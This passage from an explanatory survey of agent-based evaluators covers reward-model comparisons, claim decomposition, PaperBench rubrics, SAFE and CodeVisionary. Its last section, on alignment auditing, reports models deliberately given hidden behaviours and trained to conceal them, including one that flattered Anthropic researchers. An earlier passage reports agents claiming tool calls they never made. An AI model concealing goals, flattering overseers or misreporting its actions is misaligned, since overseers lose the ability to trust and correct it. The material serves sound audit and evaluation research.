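|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Agent | TIR-Judge-8B | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Agent | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Agent | Qwen3-8B | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Agent | Qwen3-8B | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Agent | Themis-7B | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
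| Think-RM | No agent | Think-RM-7B | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | No agent | RRM-7B | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | No agent | RM-R1-Distill-7B | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

You et al. conclude that agents have no uniform advantage. Only TIR-Judge does well throughout, and on JudgeBench two of the three models without an agent score slightly higher than it does. Agentic Reward Model's second place on RewardBench is also doubtful, because its overall score is listed as 87.6 but its four category scores average 85.1. Every other overall score in that column equals the average of its category scores.

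This comparison can't show whether tools help, because it doesn't test any model both with and without them. The three methods without an agent use models trained specifically to grade answers. Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent ran on Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, so their low scores could come from the difference in training rather than from the checks they carry out.

The benchmarks also give an agent little evidence to find, because both answers are already in the prompt and a careful reader can often choose between them without looking anything up. You et al. themselves say that such comparisons only partly capture the value of seeking evidence.

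Pairs of answers do not rule out a benefit from tools, though. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, added web search and code execution to existing judges and measured how often they chose the right answer. The results depended on the material:

- **Hard programming problems:** a judge based on GPT-3.5 improved from 31% to 71%. Without tools, every judge did worse than guessing, because the judges tended to prefer wrong programs by GPT-4 to the correct reference solutions.
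- **Long factual answers with planted errors:** GPT-4o with a simple prompt improved from 63% to 81%. A longer prompt alone brought it to 78%, and tools then added only 2 points.
- **Hard arithmetic problems:** results were mixed, and one judge without tools beat every version with them.
- **Easy programming problems:** judges based on GPT-4-class models already scored above 97%, and tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points.
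- **Chat and safety:** tools lowered accuracy by less than 2 points at worst.

Most of the improvement on factual answers came from the longer prompt, which had GPT-4o write its own answer first and then compare. It is therefore worth trying a better prompt before building an agent.

Findeis and colleagues also automated the decision about whether to use tools. Their system first asks a model questions such as whether running code would help, and it returns the ordinary judge's verdict if no tool seems useful. On chat and safety items, it returned that verdict 74% of the time and called tools for the rest. Of the 30 errors the researchers read, 9 involved the wrong tool. In some of these, the system checked facts when it should have chosen the answer that refused an unsafe request.

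### Judging phone agents from screenshots

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, August 2026) reports a further null result. The researchers collected 931 trajectories of agents operating Android apps, and graduate students labelled 52.8% of them successful. The researchers ran six judging methods on five language models. Five methods came from earlier benchmarks, and the sixth was a simple baseline that shows the model the actions and up to 48 screenshots in one prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

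| Method | What the judge reads | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM-4.6V | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Actions, up to 48 screenshots | **85.7** | **90.8** | **90.9** | 84.9 | 86.0 |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with taps marked | 80.1 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 82.2 | 84.7 |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, screen elements, summary of steps | 84.9 | 82.8 | 89.3 | **86.1** | **87.2** |
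| AndroidArena | Mostly text: actions and screen elements | 84.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 79.0 |
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its elements | 81.5 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots, for one sub-goal at a time | 80.0 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 81.3 |

The baseline was the most accurate method with three of the five models, though its lead over the runner-up was never statistically significant. With the other two models, it was not significantly less accurate than the best method. Across all 25 comparisons with the established methods, it was significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in none.

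The benchmark tests whether extra steps help when the evidence stays the same. The essential-states method splits the task into sub-goals and checks each one, which arguably meets the survey's definition of an agent evaluator. With GPT-5-mini, this method was almost 13 points less accurate than the baseline. None of the six methods operates the phone, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent that gathers evidence would do better.

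With GPT-5-mini, the baseline's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 90.8% when Wang and colleagues gave it the full set of screenshots instead of only the last one. Evidently, a prompt that includes the record of a phone session can provide most of the evidence needed for a judgement.

Some errors did require inspecting the phone itself. With GPT-5-mini, at least four of the five established methods failed on each of 48 trajectories. In 7 of these, the agent had changed something that the screenshots did not show, such as a setting that an evaluator could open and inspect. In another 8, the judges accepted a screen that looked right without verifying the answer on it. But in the largest group, 12 trajectories, the judges relied too heavily on the final screenshot when earlier ones showed success, so they needed to read the screenshots they already had more carefully.

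### When tools make a difference

How much decisive evidence the simpler judge lacks may explain both the gains and the null results. Tools helped most when the judge had a log of clicks but not the finished slide, or a hard program but not the result of running it. The DevAI comparison, where the agent evaluator opened the submitted files, fits this pattern. Tools helped little in judging chat answers, and extra steps helped little in judging phone sessions whose screenshots were already in the prompt.

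An agent can help when a judge lacks evidence, but the model must also interpret what it finds, and deepseek-v3.2's errors often occur at this step. The judge must also have room to improve. If it is already right 97% of the time, a faulty check could lower its accuracy more than a good one could raise it.

A developer can test for these conditions before building an agent. Anthropic recommends starting an evaluation with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. With so few tasks, the developer can find the missing evidence by hand, add it to the prompt and rerun the fixed-context judge. If the verdicts improve, an agent that can find the same evidence is worth trying. If they don't, the problem is probably in the rubric or in how the model reads the evidence, neither of which search tools would fix.

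## Splitting the judgement into separate checks

The question "Is this report good?" is too broad for a single search or test, so agent evaluators usually break it into criteria, such as whether a date is right or a cited source exists. A sub-agent or a separate model call can then check each criterion.

### The assumption behind splitting

This approach assumes that an evaluator can recover a hard judgement from easier ones. For $n$ criteria,

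$$\hat{y} = h(f_1, \ldots, f_n), \qquad f_i = c_i(x_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the check for criterion $i$, $x_i$ is the part of the item available to the check, and $f_i$ is the finding. The rule $h$ combines the findings into the verdict $\hat{y}$. The verdict is reliable only if the checks are easy enough to get right and the findings together contain everything the verdict depends on.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed splitting up judgements as a way to train AI systems on tasks whose results people can't judge unaided. In its scheme, recursive reward modelling, a person trains a simple agent, uses it as an assistant while judging the work of a more capable agent, and then repeats the process. One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot and character development, check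 the spelling and assess the flow of the prose, all of which are easier than writing a novel.

The paper warns that the list of checks must be exhaustive. If nobody assesses some aspect of the novel, a system trained on the verdicts may change that aspect in any direction. The paper suggests having one agent draft the list and another look for omissions. It leaves open whether small mistakes by the assistants would grow into larger ones further up the chain.

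Factored cognition is the broader idea of dividing thinking into parts that people or machines can do without seeing the rest. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested it on people. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote one clearly true or clearly false claim about each. They backed the claim with subclaims and the subclaims with short quotes, and a second expert added quotes against them. Each participant then judged single steps of the argument without seeing the review. The method accepted a claim only if every step seemed sound.

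The method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so 69% of its verdicts were right. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. However, the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%. Participants also disagreed widely about the same steps. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that splitting the judgement works, even on one-page texts.

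### Qualities that belong to the whole

The main objection to splitting the judgement is that separate checks can miss qualities that belong to the whole text. For example, an argument's conclusion may not follow even if every sentence is true.

Ought's experiment produced several such cases. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Participants found this convincing, but the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic take on history, not its political statement. Ought examined nine false claims that participants had wrongly accepted, and in eight of them the participants had overlooked some kind of missing evidence. The second expert could rebut claims only with quotes, so they couldn't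 point out that evidence was missing.

Another review retold a film's scenes at length. No single sentence revealed much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole was favourable.

An evaluator can still include a criterion such as "the conclusion follows from the evidence", as long as the judge is given the whole item for that check. Splitting makes this criterion no easier to apply, but the judge no longer has to verify dates at the same time.

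An evaluator can also choose the wrong checks, even if it answers each one correctly. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out a similar problem with agents that hand subtasks to copies of themselves, where rewarding solved subtasks does not show that they were the right subtasks to create.

### Splitting by factual claim

For long factual texts, the natural unit is the claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, broke model-written biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. The score of a text $y$ is the share of its facts that a trusted source supports:

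$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

$A_y$ is the list of facts, $C$ is the source (here Wikipedia), and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. ChatGPT scored 58%, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit.

The formula gives every fact equal weight and assumes that the source is consistent and sufficient to check each one. It also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

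The way a text is split also changes its score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied six splitting methods to the same biographies and got different scores. One example is the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. If a method splits the sentence into "French mathematician" and "philosopher and food critic", both claims are false and the score is 0%. If it separates all four descriptions, two are true and the score is 50%.

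The method that split the text most finely produced an average of 42 facts per biography that the original text supported, compared with 20 for the coarsest method. Splitting can also introduce errors. A method based on grammatical analysis turned a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any fact that the original sentence does not support, but this can't recover information that was lost in the splitting.

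Splitting text very finely can remove the words that made a fact true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. "France has a population of 64.5 million" drops both the year and the exclusion. Keeping the sentence whole preserves them, but then one wrong year makes the entire claim false. TriQua keeps the core fact together with its qualifiers and scores each separately, so a claim with a wrong year would lose only a third of the credit. With the main model, this reduced the average gap between its scores and human scores from 0.092 to 0.082, on a scale from 0 to 1.

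Short claims may be better judged whole. Liu and colleagues also tested claims that came with the relevant evidence, using two sizes of Qwen3.5. The table gives F1 in per cent.

| Method | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| TriQua | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| VeriScore (full sentences) | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| RefChecker (bare facts) | 81.1 | 81.5 |

*DecMetrics* (2025) reports a similar slight drop. In both studies a claim passed only if all its parts did, so one mistaken rejection was enough to fail a true claim. Liu and colleagues' test also favours direct checking, because the evaluator already had the evidence. Splitting may help more when an evaluator has to search for evidence, since a narrow claim makes a more precise query, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

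### Splitting by weighted requirement

Programs and research projects have to do things as well as state them, so the criteria for judging them are usually requirements. *PaperBench*, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), tests AI agents on replicating 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric. The root requires the agent to reproduce the paper's core contributions, and the branches divide this into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. One of these final requirements, or leaves, is that a network should sort its input rewards into 32 bins.

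The rubrics have between 69 and 1,963 leaves, for a total of 8,316. The judge passes or fails each leaf, and every requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of its children's scores. There are three kinds of leaf:

| Kind of leaf | Question for the judge | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the source code implement this correctly? | 0.72 |
| Execution | Did running the submitted script carry this out? | 0.82 |
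| Result match | Do the results agree with the paper? | 0.94 |

The F1 figures are for OpenAI's o3-mini, which judged each leaf in a separate call after selecting the most relevant files. The researchers compared its verdicts with human verdicts on partial replications of five papers. Its overall F1 was 0.83, against 0.49 for random guessing. It did best when it could compare recorded results with the paper, and worst when it had to decide from the code alone whether an implementation was correct.

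Grading one submission with o3-mini cost about 66 USD. The larger o1 model scored 0.84 and cost 830 USD. An expert would cost an estimated 1,200 USD, assuming 12 hours of work at 100 USD an hour.

Grading with the rubric relies on the assumption that a submission that satisfies all of a requirement's children also satisfies the requirement itself. The accuracy figures don't show whether this is true, because they compare the judge with people on each leaf separately. Whether it is true depends on the skill of the people who wrote the rubrics.

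Starace and colleagues also tried a coarser split, in which they merged everything below the third level of the tree and the judge gave each merged branch a score between 0 and 1. This made grading ten times cheaper and barely changed the overall score of the one submission they present, though they saw unsatisfactory results elsewhere. They expect that better judges will need less detailed rubrics.

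### Splitting by aspect or by step

The example of the novel splits the judgement by aspect, into plot, characters and prose. You et al. describe Multi-Agent Verification, a system in which each verifier examines a different aspect of an answer and their approvals are combined without any discussion between them. Each check can read the whole text, so it has context that a check on a single claim might lack. But aspects tend to overlap, so an unsupported statistic could lower a report's marks for accuracy, rigour and usefulness.

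An evaluator can check a trajectory or a mathematical argument step by step. MATH-VF, another system in the survey, rewrites informal mathematical reasoning as formal statements, which critics and tools then check one at a time.

Scripts can handle some of these checks when the system being evaluated is an agent. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) separates facts that can be checked against the trajectory from scores that depend on a judge's opinion. He found agents that said they had logged or updated something but had never called the tool for it. A script can catch this by comparing the agent's message with the recorded calls. Bousetouane works for the company that makes the testing software used in the study, but anyone with the trajectories could repeat the check.

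Judging a step in isolation can also be unfair. A coding agent may break a test and repair it ten steps later, so an evaluator applying a criterion about the finished program should not fail the agent for the temporary error. But if a criterion forbids deleting a customer's data, the evaluator should fail an agent that does so, even if the agent later restores the files.

### Who should write the criteria

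For PaperBench, two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the original paper's authors then corrected it and clarified anything the paper left unclear. This took several weeks and many tens of hours per paper. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality.

Expert involvement doesn't guarantee good criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected human-validated criteria from four benchmarks and discarded about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

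In PaperBench's preliminary experiments, models such as o1 summarised papers well but struggled to write a reliable rubric from start to finish, and people found the long drafts hard to review. These experiments date from early 2025, so they are poor evidence about current models.

The third option is for a model to write a draft and people to correct it. Min and colleagues did this for their atomic facts to save annotators time. Wanner and colleagues instead put expert effort into rewriting the example splits in the prompt, and the number of supported facts per biography rose from about 32 to 42. The wording of the instruction mattered much less than the examples.

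None of these studies compares all three options on the same items. Having experts correct a model's draft seems a sensible default when the criteria are short enough to review. Writing a rubric entirely by hand is easier to justify if it will be reused many times. Bousetouane gives the same reason for having experts set the criteria before testing begins.

### How reliably models check a criterion

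Peng and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether a model can tell if an item meets one clearly written criterion. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases. In 1,615 of them the item is a research report, with an average length of about 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models read). In the other 843 it is a coding agent's trajectory, with an average length of about 49,400 tokens.

Two groups of people independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers rechecked the evidence to settle the rest. The judges were 18 models with a fixed context, so the study tests careful reading rather than search. The scores are balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over four categories of criteria.

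| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of the two groups) | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best model roughly matched people on research reports and came close on coding trajectories. As in the DevAI study, the people helped write the answer key, which slightly favours them. On coding, the hired annotators scored 94.8 and the internal group scored 86.2, with GPT-5.4 between them.

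Even so, errors add up over a whole rubric. If a judge is right on each criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every criterion in a ten-item rubric right for only about 35% of the outputs it grades ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

The judges made two main kinds of error. First, they treated partial evidence that a response met a criterion as enough to pass it. For example, one criterion forbade an assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused but mentioned the hidden rule behind the refusal, and the judge passed the response because refusing was right. Second, they added requirements that were not in the criteria. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, failed an answer that described the right software filters because the answer did not call them a necessary safeguard.

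Peng and colleagues also tested whether a judge could save time by checking several criteria in one call. On research reports, the effects were mixed and mostly small. On coding trajectories, every model tested lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call. GLM-5.1 lost 5 points with two criteria and 35 with five. The figures are rough because this test used only a fifth of the benchmark, but the losses are large enough to favour separate calls for long trajectories.

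The researchers had already removed vague, compound and duplicate criteria, so their results apply to well-written rubrics and do not show how a judge would perform with a poorly written one.

### A short report split into ten criteria

Suppose a client asks for a report of at most 100 words, with sources, on how well Foundayo will sell and whether health insurers will pay for it. The following report is invented for illustration:

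> The FDA approved the weight-loss pill Foundayo on 1 May 2026 (FDA list). In its first month, it won 9% of new prescriptions among patients who paid for weight-loss drugs themselves (pharmacy survey). It costs less per month than either leading injection (price lists). Most patients would rather take a pill than inject themselves (pharmacy survey). Foundayo will therefore be the best-selling weight-loss drug within two years.

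A model reads the request and the report and proposes ten criteria:

| | Criterion | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The approval date matches the FDA's list | |
| 2 | Foundayo won 9% of new prescriptions in its first month | Lost context |
| 3 | Foundayo costs less per month than either leading injection | |
| 4 | The pharmacy survey shows that most patients prefer pills | |
| 5 | Every factual claim has a source | Overlaps with 6 |
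| 6 | The price comparison has a source | Overlaps with 5 |
| 7 | Every cited source exists | |
| 8 | The forecast follows from the evidence | |
| 9 | The report is insightful | Vague |
| 10 | The report has at most 100 words | |

Criterion 8 has no fault, but checking it requires the whole report. The first four claims could all be true without Foundayo being the best-selling drug.

Criterion 9 is vague, which shows when two people, or two runs of the same model, reach different verdicts and give unrelated reasons. One might praise the forecast while the other complains that the report is obvious. Peng and colleagues removed a similar criterion, which required the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date or source. A better version of criterion 9 would be "The report names at least one thing that could hold sales back".

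**Criteria 5 and 6 overlap.** You can tell because one change to the report reverses both verdicts. If the writer deletes the source for the price comparison, the report fails both criteria and loses two points out of ten for one fault. Liu and colleagues found the same problem with factual claims, and their scores moved closer to human scores when they counted repeated facts only once. The developer can drop criterion 6.

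**Criterion 2 has lost its context.** It no longer says that the 9% covers only prescriptions for patients who paid for the drug themselves. If the share among all patients was 4%, the evaluator could find that number in a search and fail a true sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes a checklist that a model can use to test whether each subclaim makes sense on its own. The simplest repair is to put the missing words back. Another, described in *The Warrant Gap* (2026), is to check each fact a second time with the full claim in view.

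The client asked about insurers and the report doesn't cover them, but none of the ten criteria mentions insurers, so a corrected version of the report could pass them all and still leave insurers out. Searching more on the existing criteria or changing their weights would not help, because neither would produce a finding about insurers. The gap doesn't show in the findings, so to notice it the developer has to match each part of the client's request to a criterion. Another test is to take a good report that does cover insurers, delete that passage and run the evaluator again. If the score stays the same, the rubric is missing a criterion.

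## Gathering evidence with tools and tests

Once an evaluator has its criteria, it needs evidence for each one. You et al. examined 34 evaluators that use tools and found that running code and searching were the most common ways to gather evidence. Few could operate an application as a user would.

### What each tool can show

A useful finding includes the evidence behind its verdict. For the Foundayo approval date, it should include the date on the FDA's list, the page's address and the day the evaluator opened the page. The day matters because pages change, and a price that was right when the writer looked it up can be wrong by the time the evaluator checks it. The source can also be weak. If three news sites copied the wrong date from one press release, their agreement would seem to confirm it.

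Running a program can expose faults that a reader misses. *CodeVisionary* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a C program that uses the `sleep` function without including the header that declares it. A judge that only read the program gave it full marks, but the program would not have compiled. However, tests cover only the inputs the evaluator tried. Another program in the paper calculates a student's average grade. It would pass a test with three courses but divides by zero if the student has taken none. A good program can also crash if the evaluator installed the wrong version of a library.

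An evaluator that inspects files or a database finds a record, such as a booking in Cambridge with the party size left blank. The record shows the current state but not how it came about. The booking may have existed before the agent started, or someone may have changed it since, so it helps to compare the state before and after the agent's work. File names can also mislead, as with the made-up dataset in the DevAI study.

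Evaluators can crop an image, extract its text or pass it to a model that accepts pictures. Wang and colleagues' evaluator, CodeVisionary, takes a screenshot of a web page and sends it to such a model with a question. The evaluator then relies on a second model's description, which may be wrong, and a screenshot can't show whether a button works.

To find that out, the evaluator has to use the application. One web page in the paper had a menu entry with the value "Option1", while the code behind it checked for "option1". The menu looked fine, but choosing the entry did not work as intended. An evaluator that selects the entry can notice the fault. But it learns only about the paths it tries, and it may mistake its own misplaced click for a fault in the application. Its clicks also change the application's state for later checks.

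### SAFE, a fact-checker from 2024

SAFE, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, checks long answers against Google Search. Suppose it receives a biography of the Brazilian actor Jonathan Haagensen, which mentions his role in *City of God* and adds that the film received four Academy Award nominations. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe the steps:

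1. A model splits the biography into short factual claims.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, so "the film" becomes "*City of God*".
3. It discards claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It writes a search query and collects the results, five times for each claim by default.
5. It decides whether the results support the claim.

SAFE wrongly rejected this claim because it misread a search result. The result listed "75 wins & 50 nominations" next to the words "Academy Awards". The 50 nominations covered awards of every kind, but SAFE counted them all as Academy Award nominations. Later queries returned the same line, so searching again added no new evidence.

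Zhao and colleagues compared SAFE with FActScore and with their own system, BAFE, on 786 claims from model-written biographies. Three people with full access to the web labelled each claim, and their majority vote was the reference label. The counts of matching claims were calculated from the published percentages.

| Evaluator | Where it looks | Agreement | Matching claims | Cost per biography | Time per biography |
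|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | 550 | 0.02 USD | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | Google, five queries per claim | 84.48% | 664 | 0.49 USD | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google query | 89.31% | 702 | 0.07 USD | 7.2 minutes |

Most of FActScore's errors occur because it checks statements against a single Wikipedia page. For example, it rejected a correct statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the statement came from an actor's biography, and the actor's Wikipedia page does not name the director.

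Zhao and colleagues criticise SAFE for relying on search snippets, which often lack context, and for repeating searches that bring back duplicates and noise. They also consider the relevance check in step 3 unnecessary, because they saw no completely irrelevant claims in current models' answers.

Their comparison has limits. They designed the winning system, which led SAFE by 38 claims. All 786 claims come from only 18 biographies, and claims about one person often depend on the same few pages, so the effective sample is smaller than 786. Some mismatches also have no right answer. The three people disagreed on 101 claims, often because the wording was ambiguous. One claim was that *City of Men* is a TV series, but a film has the same title.

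BAFE also can't catch a false claim that its Wikipedia check supports, a weakness that the overall agreement figure doesn't show. It accepts every claim that passes this check and sends only the rest to Google, so the second check can correct the first only when the first failed to support a true claim.

### What newer fact-checkers do differently

SAFE runs the same number of searches on an obvious claim as on an obscure one, while the newer systems in the survey by You and colleagues adjust the effort to the claim. OpenReward and TALE look for outside evidence only when the evidence they already have seems insufficient. TALE also refines its search using a running record of its queries, the evidence they returned and its comments on that evidence. For the *City of God* claim, this record could show that a second query returned the same line as the first, and that a page listing the film's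 Academy Award nominations was still missing.

Some newer systems collect arguments for and against a claim, then use the difference in confidence between the two sides to decide whether to collect more. This guards against a common problem in which a search based on a false claim tends to find pages that repeat it. UrduFactCheck searches in more than one language because there may be little written about a claim in Urdu. Both approaches still fail if the best page the system finds is wrong.

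### Choosing a tool and knowing when to stop

The simplest way to choose a tool is to use a fixed rule. VerifiAgent, for example, chooses one based on the type of reasoning in the answer. If it misclassifies the reasoning, it uses the wrong tool.

Other evaluators use tools only when the evidence looks insufficient, as in the method of Badshah and colleagues. This saves searches on easy items, but a judge that is confidently wrong never starts a search.

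The evaluator can also choose each check based on what it has already found. If a program crashes, the evaluator might open the error log, see that a file is missing and then check whether the instructions mentioned that file. This approach works well for finding faults that nobody anticipated, but two runs on the same item may involve different checks.

An evaluator also needs a rule for when to stop. Some evaluators stop when they have completed their planned checks or reached a limit on turns, though in *AJ-Bench* a higher limit improved the verdicts. Others stop when several judges agree, when the verdict no longer changes, or when the evidence seems sufficient. You et al. warn that none of these signals by itself shows that the evaluator's confidence is justified. SAFE's five searches on *City of God* would have satisfied a rule based on unchanged results, because they kept returning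 the same misleading line.

It is safer to define sufficient evidence before the search begins. For the approval date, the evaluator could stop once it has opened the FDA's own list. For the claim about Foundayo's share of prescriptions, it could stop when it finds the original survey or reaches a set number of queries. If it reaches that limit without finding any evidence, it should report that it found none, which is different from reporting that the claim is false.

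### Several kinds of evidence in one evaluation

CodeVisionary uses most of these tools together. Given a programming request and a model's answer, it sets up a Docker container, an isolated environment where it can install software and run code. It then splits the request into requirements and plans a check for each one. It can run the program, write tests, take screenshots, click through a page, search the web or use a linter, which looks for errors in code without running it. After each step it writes a short report, and it can revise the rest of the plan. This stage can take up to 40 turns. Three model judges then read the reports and score the answer from 0 to 4.

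The web search matters when a programming language has changed since the model was trained. One request required a feature new in Python 3.14. The answer used it correctly, but a judge without tools treated both the feature and the version as nonexistent and so marked the answer down.

Wang and colleagues used CodeVisionary to score 363 answers to difficult programming tasks and measured the correlation between its scores and experts' scores for the same answers. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. They also repeated the test with one group of tools removed at a time.

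| Version | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| All tools | 0.301 |
| No screenshots or clicking | 0.268 |
| No web search or linter | 0.249 |
| No running of programs or tests | 0.205 |
| Best of three judges without tools | 0.084 |

Running the code helped most. The smaller differences may be partly due to chance, since another experiment in the paper, using the default three judges, gave a correlation of 0.365. Even the full system did poorly, since a correlation of 0.3 means that its scores account for only about 9% of the variation in the experts' scores.

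One possible reason is that the evaluator often didn't run code, which was its best source of evidence. It ran programs 210 times and unit tests 84 times, so at least 69 of the 363 answers received neither, though some of these may have contained nothing to run. Its most common action, at 29% of the total, was assessing the code by reading it.

On a collection of short Python snippets, the tools made little difference. CodeVisionary matched the experts' ranking slightly better than the best judge without tools (0.637 against 0.596), but its ordinary correlation was slightly lower (0.644 against 0.655). A judge can probably find most of the faults in a few lines of code by reading them.

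### Evaluators that create the situation they judge

Some behaviour appears only when something provokes it, so a record in which nobody insults a character can't show how that character handles an insult. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the games company KRAFTON, addresses this problem in a simulated household of five family members. Designers wrote 32 criteria for the characters' behaviour, including whether a character who agrees to fetch a coffee does so.

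For each criterion, the evaluator first chooses which family member to play. It then repeats five steps:

1. **Inspect.** It looks up who is nearby, how they are related and what has just happened.
2. **Plan.** It chooses a situation to create and decides what would count as a pass, a fail or insufficient evidence.
3. **Elicit.** It creates the situation by talking and acting like any other character, for example by asking for a coffee.
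4. **Observe.** It records the reply and what the other character does afterwards.
5. **Decide.** It gives a verdict or tries again with a different approach.

A character fails if it agrees to the coffee and then wanders off. The evaluator's own words and actions don't count as evidence. The evaluator ends the test early only if further attempts are unlikely to change the verdict.

The researchers compared it with two judges that worked from logs of ordinary sessions. One read the log once, and the other was an agent that could search and reread it. All three used the same model and scoring rules. The tests covered 288 cases, and the comparison with human labels covered 258 of them.

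| Judge | Cases with a verdict | Agreement with people | Passes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the log | 161 (56%) | 33% | 73 of 114 | 12 of 144 |
| Searches the log | 156 (54%) | 40% | 58 of 114 | 46 of 144 |
| Takes part | 265 (92%) | 70% | 93 of 114 | 87 of 144 |

The gap was widest for criteria about conflict, where the evaluator that took part agreed with people 96% of the time and the other two agreed 17% of the time. That evaluator agreed with people only 33% of the time on criteria about memory, because the relevant evidence is scattered through a long history and a new conversation reveals little of it.

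In the agreement figures, "insufficient evidence" counts as a mismatch, so the figures combine how often a judge reached a verdict with how often that verdict was right. The published counts allow a rough separation of the two. When they gave a verdict, the agent that searched the log was right between 67% and 83% of the time, and the evaluator that took part was right between 70% and 77% of the time. These ranges allow for the 30 cases outside the comparison with people. Creating situations therefore let the evaluator judge many more cases, but there is no sign that its verdicts were more accurate than the other agent's.

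It also missed 57 of the 144 failures. It declined to give a verdict in only 23 cases overall, so it must have passed at least 34 of the failures, or about 24%.

### Auditing language models

Anthropic uses similar methods to look for unwanted behaviour in language models, which it calls alignment auditing. In July 2025, Anthropic described three agents for this work and tested them on models in which researchers had deliberately planted a behaviour:

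- **The investigator** looks for a hidden goal by talking to the model, searching its training data and examining its internal workings. It found the goal in 13% of attempts.
- **The evaluation agent** writes and runs a test for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its test could tell models with the behaviour from models without it.
- **The red-teaming agent** holds hundreds of conversations at once, looking for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

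The investigator tended to fixate on its first idea, so Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and had an outer loop pool their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. That is a large improvement, but only four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would reach 43% if the system always recognised the right answer ($1 - 0.87^4 \approx 0.43$). Many runs probably failed in the same way, or the outer loop overlooked correct answers. Anthropic also developed the investigator on the same puzzle it used for the test, so its success rate may be lower on other models.

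*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a much broader test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit it. An investigator that could only chat with the model succeeded about 37% of the time. The most effective additions, which raised this above 50%, used a helper model to write many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the answers to the investigator. The scoring was generous, because the investigator could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

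In one case, a model praised the work of Anthropic researchers extravagantly but behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversation never revealed this. The investigator had the model write messages as if it were a user, and some of them introduced the writer as an Anthropic researcher. When the investigator sent those messages back, the model responded with the same praise.

Better tools did not always lead to better audits. Some tools reliably produced revealing evidence when researchers used them directly, but the investigator agent often called them only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. It also followed false leads, or found the hidden behaviour but treated it as an incidental quirk. A developer should therefore test a tool with the agent that will use it.

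Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, lets other researchers run this kind of audit. The researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. An auditor model plays the users and simulates the results of any tools the target model calls, and it can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the conversation for traits such as deception and flattery. The first release included results for 14 models on 111 scenarios.

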